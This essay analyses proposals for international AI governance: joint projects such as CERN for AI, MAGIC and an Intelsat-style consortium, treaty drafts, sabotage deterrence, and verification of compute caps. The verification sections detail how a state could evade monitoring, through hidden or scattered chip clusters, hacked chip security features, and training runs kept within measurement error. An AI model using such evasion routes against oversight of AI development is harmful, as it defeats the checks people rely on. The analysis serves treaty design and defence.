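European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and they share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to pool Europe's AI resources in a similar way, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024).

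The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), with an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The founders would be EU countries, their close economic partners, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send a political representative to the board, which would appoint the director and approve major releases. A country's votes would depend partly on how much it had paid.

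The laboratory would publish its first models openly. If later models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to vetted companies, and if that became too risky, it would keep the weights and sell access. Only trusted allies could be full members, so China and Russia could at most take part in less sensitive work. The plan doesn't stop anyone else from building the same thing. The laboratory might produce safer methods that others copy, but American and Chinese companies would keep racing, with a new competitor.

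In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose ending the race to build advanced AI by banning its development everywhere except at a single secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium's researchers work without being rushed by competitors.

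Hausenloy and colleagues suggest capping each training run at 10²⁴ operations. Even Sber's GigaChat 4, which is well behind the frontier, would exceed that cap nearly five times over. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and member states would track chips and refuse to sell them to nonmembers. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would first try to make models as capable as existing ones but provably safe. It would build stronger models only if that worked, and otherwise wait.

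The first benefits for signatories would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. Profits from general-purpose AI would come later, and the proposal has no formula for dividing them. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, but they would lose their frontier business, and the proposal promises them no compensation. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether any of this is politically feasible. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans.

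The third design follows Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed ground stations abroad. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes, and under the initial terms its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the US share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also had to persuade some European countries. In return for these terms, it promised to renegotiate them, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share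 at 40 per cent.

The 2025 report left the terms of an AI version open, and the 2026 note proposes some. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the model, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need permission for any training run outside the project that exceeds 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MAGIC cap. The note accepts faster AI development in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project slow down later.

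The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that kept to the training limit. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition is important because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the American share would be

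52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5 per cent,

which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally. The draft treaty attached to the note leaves out the second condition, so its allies would have much less protection than the main proposal gives them.

China could buy shares as an ordinary member. If it stayed out but kept to the limit, it could buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also share in the 10 per cent, half of which is divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1 per cent of the project.

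An American-led consortium would be a poor offer for China, whose best models trail American ones by four to eight months. The Soviet Union launched a rival satellite system in 1971, but it stayed small, partly because Soviet technology lagged and most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. China has stronger technology and more reason to compete than the Soviet Union had, so the consortium would probably push it to race harder.

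### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The nearest equivalent from a company is a clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But the principles the company published in April do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026). In the same period, Sam Altman wrote that the technology should be shared so widely that no one had "the ring", which is almost the opposite of joining a single project. OpenAI has therefore not repeated the promise or clearly withdrawn it. The promise was always weak, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safe enough and close enough to qualify. OpenAI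 has not publicly offered to assist any of the other companies working towards self-improving AI.

### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of an earlier dangerous technology, atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal set out the idea in the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). In a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, they concluded that outlawing atomic weapons and relying on inspectors would not bring security. Power stations and bombs need much the same materials and plants, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The two groups wanted an international authority to run the "dangerous" activities, including uranium mining, and to leave the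 "safe" ones to states. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reason.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), offered a choice between world peace and world destruction. He also added a demand that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan would have worked in roughly this order:

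1. States agree on a treaty that creates the authority and sets the punishments.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium, sends inspectors into every country and takes over the dangerous plants.
3. The United States shares its knowledge in stages, as the controls take effect.
4. Once the whole system works, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb before the United States gave up any of its bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse five days later. In a telegram that month, Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviet Union had offered to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Detailed arrangements for control would come afterwards, so the United States would have had to disarm before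 it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, his main objection was that the authority would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and the United States could count on the majority. Soviet leaders also did not want foreign inspectors in their country.

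A fairer order might not have changed the result. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb with information its spies had taken from Los Alamos. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files on the talks. According to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

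A joint AI project would require one country to make concessions first and trust the other to keep its commitments. Under Forethought's terms, China would stop frontier training at the start and then depend on a project with an American majority for its dividends and access. The reverse order would be just as hard for the United States, which could not take back shared model weights if China then cheated.

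Forethought's note describes one way for both sides to give something up at the same time. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Each founder could also shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to protect allies from an American takeover, but they could in principle protect rivals from each other. Each rival would still have to believe that the other had no secret copy, and either could stop the project during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

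### Why ITER could include rivals

The United States, China and Russia are already building an experimental fusion reactor together in southern France. The project, called ITER, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful energy. Its other members are the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the idea in 1985, and the members signed the agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by making parts. All members may use the results. Russia continued to deliver parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

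ITER's members can share what they learn partly because the payoff is distant. ITER plans to start research operations in 2034 and will never sell electricity, so sharing loses them no sales. Advanced AI already earns money, so a state that moved its best researchers and chips into a common project would lose income at once.

ITER also has little military use. The reactor would be useless as a weapon, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified most of their research on ITER's kind of fusion in 1958. By contrast, the skill that lets a capable AI model repair software also helps it break into a bank's computers. Members could ask the project not to train for hacking, but they could not easily remove the ability without making the model worse at programming.

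Governments have led ITER from the start, whereas private companies have most of the chips, models and expertise in advanced AI. China's government could probably order its companies to cooperate. The US government would have to buy its companies out, hire them or compel them by law, and their shareholders would resist.

Fusion offers a partial test of these explanations. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by 2025, as investors came to think the payoff might be closer, and China and the United States now support their own national efforts. ITER has survived, but its members increasingly compete outside it. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to start a joint project before anyone expects to profit from it, which is no longer possible for advanced AI.

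Cost also gives states less reason to build advanced AI together than to build ITER, the international fusion reactor. Hausenloy and colleagues note that no single nation could replicate ITER because of its cost and complexity. ITER will cost more than €20 billion over several decades, while Meta alone invested about $70 billion in 2025, so the leading AI powers don't need each other's money.

Some AI research does resemble ITER. In October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral announced plans for a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). They gave no budget or timetable. A model that identifies particles has little commercial or military value, so scientists from rival states could plausibly work on one together.

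### What governments have funded

Europe has gone furthest. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports total initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027.

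If that billion has to last five years, it comes to about €200 million a year. The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would cost more than €10 billion a year, about 50 times as much. EFAI could do useful research on €200 million a year, but it is unlikely to match the largest American training runs unless its governments contribute far more computing power than the figures suggest.

Europe's larger sums are for infrastructure and industry:

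- In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU funding for InvestAI, a partnership with industry, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Kimmo Koski, who runs a Finnish computing centre, thought the EU should make better use of the shared supercomputers it already had.
- In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven large AI computing centres, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports.
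- Nineteen EU countries plan a joint industrial AI project worth over €10 billion, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*.

None of these would give the participating governments a single, jointly owned frontier model. Their stated purpose is also competitive. EFAI is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The day after its launch, Emmanuel Macron said of European AI, "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which includes Russia, has not announced a frontier model either.

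### Why joint rules are easier

Joint rules let each state keep its own models and show the others only enough to prove that it is complying, but a joint project requires states to share the models, or at least the methods for building them. A partner that leaves keeps much of that knowledge, so each state has to consider what its rival could do with it after the partnership ends.

States would also find it harder to share control of a joint project than to agree on limits. The United States and China could both accept the same cap on training, but only one of them could hold 52 per cent of the votes. An equal split would let each block the other, which might suit a project meant to move slowly. But the partners would still have to decide what the model may output about Taiwan, whether their armies may use it, and who gets the income. A cap on training leaves those decisions to each government.

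A project meant to end the race also needs shared limits on AI development. MAGIC depends on a worldwide cap, and Forethought's consortium depends on a ban on large training runs outside it. States would have to agree on these limits and verify compliance before they could rely on the project. A project without such limits, like the European plan, is easier to start but does not stop anyone from racing.

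The best argument for a joint project is the one Acheson and Lilienthal's group made about nuclear inspection. If only one international project may train advanced AI, an inspector who finds another large training run doesn't have to work out its purpose. But a cap on training runs that applied to everyone would make violations just as clear without a shared laboratory. The laboratory would give states a reason to accept the cap, because they would get something in return for giving up their own frontier models. Rivals could begin with a smaller exchange, such as sharing medical discoveries from narrow AI systems, and leave joint ownership of a general-purpose model until they had kept a cap for some years.

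## Treaty proposals and how compliance could be checked

A joint project among rivals would need a limit on AI training outside it and a way to check that states kept to that limit. Singapore has proposed a framework convention but no text, so the most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Other strategists doubt that states would keep such a treaty and expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

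### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote MIRI's draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt it describes could last for decades. Its main limits are on computation:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
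| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper cap is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. A cluster of sixteen H100s would need two years to reach it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre.

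The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the cap every year. States would ban research that makes training general-purpose models much more efficient, spreads training across unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. The draft describes restricting research as normally a bad idea but necessary here.

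The United States and China would run the coalition through a council in which each has a veto. This reflects who has the chips, but it seriously weakens inspections, because the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site. Either country could therefore block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it, although no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services to make up for the weakness.

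Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would turn today's export controls into a common policy. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop a dangerous project, members could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb it, whether or not its government had joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

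That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty. The draft justifies attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run comes close to one. If Russia stayed out of the treaty, attacking one of its data centres could start a war with a nuclear power.

### Deterrence without a treaty

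In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want some of the abilities that would be grounds for a pause, such as skilled hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage from its rivals before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

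A rival would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt training runs, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that threaten other states. In the race game described earlier, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone, so restraint could become the better choice even for governments that distrust each other.

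Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but under MAIM a state has to strike first, on the belief that a rival's research has gone too far. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A few researchers could find a much better algorithm without constructing any new buildings.

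Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI company could similarly restart from copies of its model in another data centre. If projects became well protected against hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would be dangerously unstable.

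Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any superpower would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should try to make the threats predictable. This forecast is reasonable, but it does not show that the outcome would be stable. The threat also has not visibly restrained anyone so far. American and Chinese companies openly plan to build AI that improves itself, and no government appears to have publicly threatened to stop them by force.

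The two designs have more in common than the arguments for them suggest, since MIRI's treaty also allows military strikes as a last resort. Under the treaty, however, states would know beforehand which training runs are forbidden, and an accused government would have a way to prove its innocence.

### Smaller agreements that could come first

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their draft soon, so they also describe earlier steps. The American and Chinese leaders could declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks or hospitals with AI. They could then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Such warnings have a precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range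 missile launches, and in the launch notification agreement that Russia and China signed in 2009.

Some of the proposed promises would be much easier to check than others. If a state failed to report an escaped model, the victims might notice the model themselves. Checking a promise not to attack first would depend on good evidence about who attacked. To check compliance with the five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, governments would have to let outsiders test their models.

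It is also easier to prove that one model passed a test than to prove that no other model exists. States could therefore agree to test every model they release long before they could verify a worldwide cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how governments could, without a treaty, align their rules for cloud companies so that each company knows who is renting large amounts of compute. The Financial Action Task Force aligns countries' rules against money laundering in the same way.

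### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the AI work a state has declared follows the rules, and that the state has not left anything out. If a country declares a data centre with 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and reports that they only run an existing chatbot, inspectors would have to confirm that report and also check for AI work the country has not declared.

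The inspectors would first count the chips and compare the total with factory and sales records. This is feasible for most new chips, because only a few companies make the processors and special memory that go into them. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, and Chinese factories also make AI chips.

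Inspectors would also want to know that the chips stay where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a new way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method was meant for export controls, but inspectors could also use it under an AI treaty.

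Next, the inspectors would look for data centres that the country had not declared. Large ones need substations and heavy power lines, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could break their cap, and how hard each would be to find:

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it |
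|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard, and harder below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |

The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to let inspectors in once the council has approved a visit. A run at the treaty's cap is small by current standards, so a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would therefore need to find the chips before anyone used them. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan for an international consortium, would take much longer, occupying 10,000 hidden H100s for more than three years.

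### Finding out what the chips are doing

The chips could report their own activity. Some have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key that the owner cannot read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some in a pilot with Anthropic.

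These features can't yet be relied on against a hostile government. The owner has the chips in its own building and can hire expert hackers to break them. Baker and colleagues expect such hackers could get past current versions. Fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chip, and 4 million new chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand attacks by a state.

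Inspectors can also monitor chips from outside, with meters that record their power use and devices that record some of the data passing between them. A separate computer that both sides trust would repeat random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work explained everything the chips had done. If a chatbot was the only declared work on 50,000 chips but accounted for only 80 per cent of their activity, the equivalent of 10,000 chips would have been doing something else.

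These measurements have a margin of error. If it were 5 per cent, the country could use 2,500 of its 50,000 chips without being noticed and reach MIRI's cap in less than five days. The best available study of verification, by Baker and colleagues, deals with much larger violations. Its methods are designed to catch those that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, 40 times the cap.

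Scher and colleagues suggest some cruder remedies. Inspectors could stay in the data center permanently, or the country could connect its chips with slow cables. Training a large model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so the country could still run a chatbot, but large training runs would become impractical.

The remaining methods rely on people, and large AI projects involve many of them. At least 287 people contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 contributed to Google's Gemini. A treaty could protect and reward people who report violations, let inspectors interview staff, and allow ordinary spying. Governments could do all this now. These methods would also make technical cheating riskier, because a state needs accomplices to tamper with chips or meters. But nobody knows how reliable they would be, and they will weaken as AI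 takes over more of the engineers' work.

| Method | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Usable now, though incomplete | Smuggled chips or secret production |
| Satellites and electricity data | Usable now for large sites | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Keeping the location secret |
| Security features in chips | Need years of work and probably new chips | Hacking or physical tampering |
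| Network taps and power meters | Need development and testing | False records, or work that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Usable now, with uncertain results | A small, loyal and closely watched staff |

### Efficient training and scattered chips

A hidden cluster becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, in three years' time, 10,000 hidden H100s could do in about six weeks what would take them more than three years today. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They expect it to delay the spread, and governments would need to use that time to build defences such as better computer security.

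A state could also spread its chips across many small sites. A thousand H100s would fit into 63 sites of no more than 16 each, none of which would have to be registered on its own. The draft treaty forbids using them together, but inspectors would struggle to notice if the state found a way to train over ordinary internet connections. Sales records and whistleblowers might still expose the project. Consumer graphics cards would be even harder to control, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies verification and enforcement methods, leaves them for later research.

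The draft was written in 2025 on the assumption that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is already out of date. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was warning that AI was helping to build its successors. A state could now break the research ban by running a permitted model in a monitored data centre.

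*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using software to scan all of the models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research. That might work, but the software would have to read the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Many democracies would find that harder to accept than a cap on training, and an authoritarian government could easily use the same software for censorship.

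### How good detection has to be

Verification does not have to catch every violation to make cheating a bad bet. In the first race game, each state gets 3 if both hold back, and a state that races alone gets 4. Suppose that a cheater gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the other side finds out in time and starts racing too. If the chance of timely detection is *d*, cheating is worth

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*.

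This is less than 3 when *d* is greater than one third.

Several weak methods could reach that level together. If three independent methods each have a 15 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. But a state that wants to cheat will choose the way least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false reports from declared data centres but only 20 per cent of secret data centres, the state will build a secret one, and cheating is worth 3.4. The methods may also not be independent, since a good counterintelligence service can thwart whistleblowers, interviewers and spies at once.

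The example leaves out several things that matter:

- The prize may be much larger. If undetected cheating paid 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed 78 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world might accept almost any risk of detection.
- Detection is useless if nobody responds. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of violations but the other side acts on only half of those findings, the effective chance is 30 per cent, which is too low.
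- Inspectors make mistakes. A false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, so Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and closer inspection before any penalty.
- The honest state gets 0 if its rival cheats successfully, so it may want far more certainty than the one-third threshold gives it.

In the second race game, an unsafe system also harms its builder, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is checking. Evidence that advanced AI endangers its builders would then improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

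### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states often fail to negotiate their way out of arms races because they can't agree on inspections. Inspectors with too little access can miss cheating, but those with too much learn things that would help their own side win a war. When no level of access avoids both problems, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

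After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Iraq had good reason to fear inspections even where it had nothing illegal to hide.

AI creates much the same problem. A register of every large data centre would help inspectors, but it would also be a list of targets for the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A government that feared such attacks would have a reason to hide its data centres even if it meant to respect the cap, so deterrence by sabotage could make a treaty harder to verify. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider model weights and algorithms much more sensitive,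 because a rival could use them at once.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access does more harm when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems, since an inspector who learns enough to tell military work from civilian work may learn a good deal about both.

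Better technology could ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In Baker and colleagues' designs, the computer that checks a model would send out very little information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". The host country would guard the exits and the cables, while the inspectors would supply the machine and make sure nobody tampered with it. Work on such designs is probably the most useful research on AI treaties, because it could change what states are willing to let each other see.

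### Missiles and germs

Nuclear and biological arms control show how much checking compliance can matter. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged the locations of these weapons, shared nearly all the flight data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them to hide their design. Each side eventually retired thousands of warheads.

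The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet Union hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach the West until 1989. This history is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project within months.

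The two treaties differed in more than inspections. START came as the Cold War was ending, when both governments wanted to cut their arsenals anyway. Missiles are also easier to inspect than germs, because a factory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe arose in 2001, when the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological convention. It argued that inspections would put the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories at risk without catching cheats.

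Large data centres resemble missile silos in that satellites can find them and inspectors can count what is inside. What the chips are used for is harder to check because, as in a biological laboratory, the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes. A treaty that limited only the number of chips in each country would therefore be easier to verify than one that limited their use, but it would also restrict much harmless AI.

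Good inspections cannot keep a treaty in force when one side no longer wants it. Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges under New START, START I's successor, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other agreements that had already collapsed, on medium-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, gives more reason for hope. It finds that states have limited arms in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

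Rivals can also test their inspection methods before they depend on them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not come into force for 16 years, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a real explosion. The treaty took effect two years later with new inspection rules. The United States and China could run a similar test at one ordinary data centre in each country. The hosts would run a chatbot and try to hide a training run, which the visitors would try to find.
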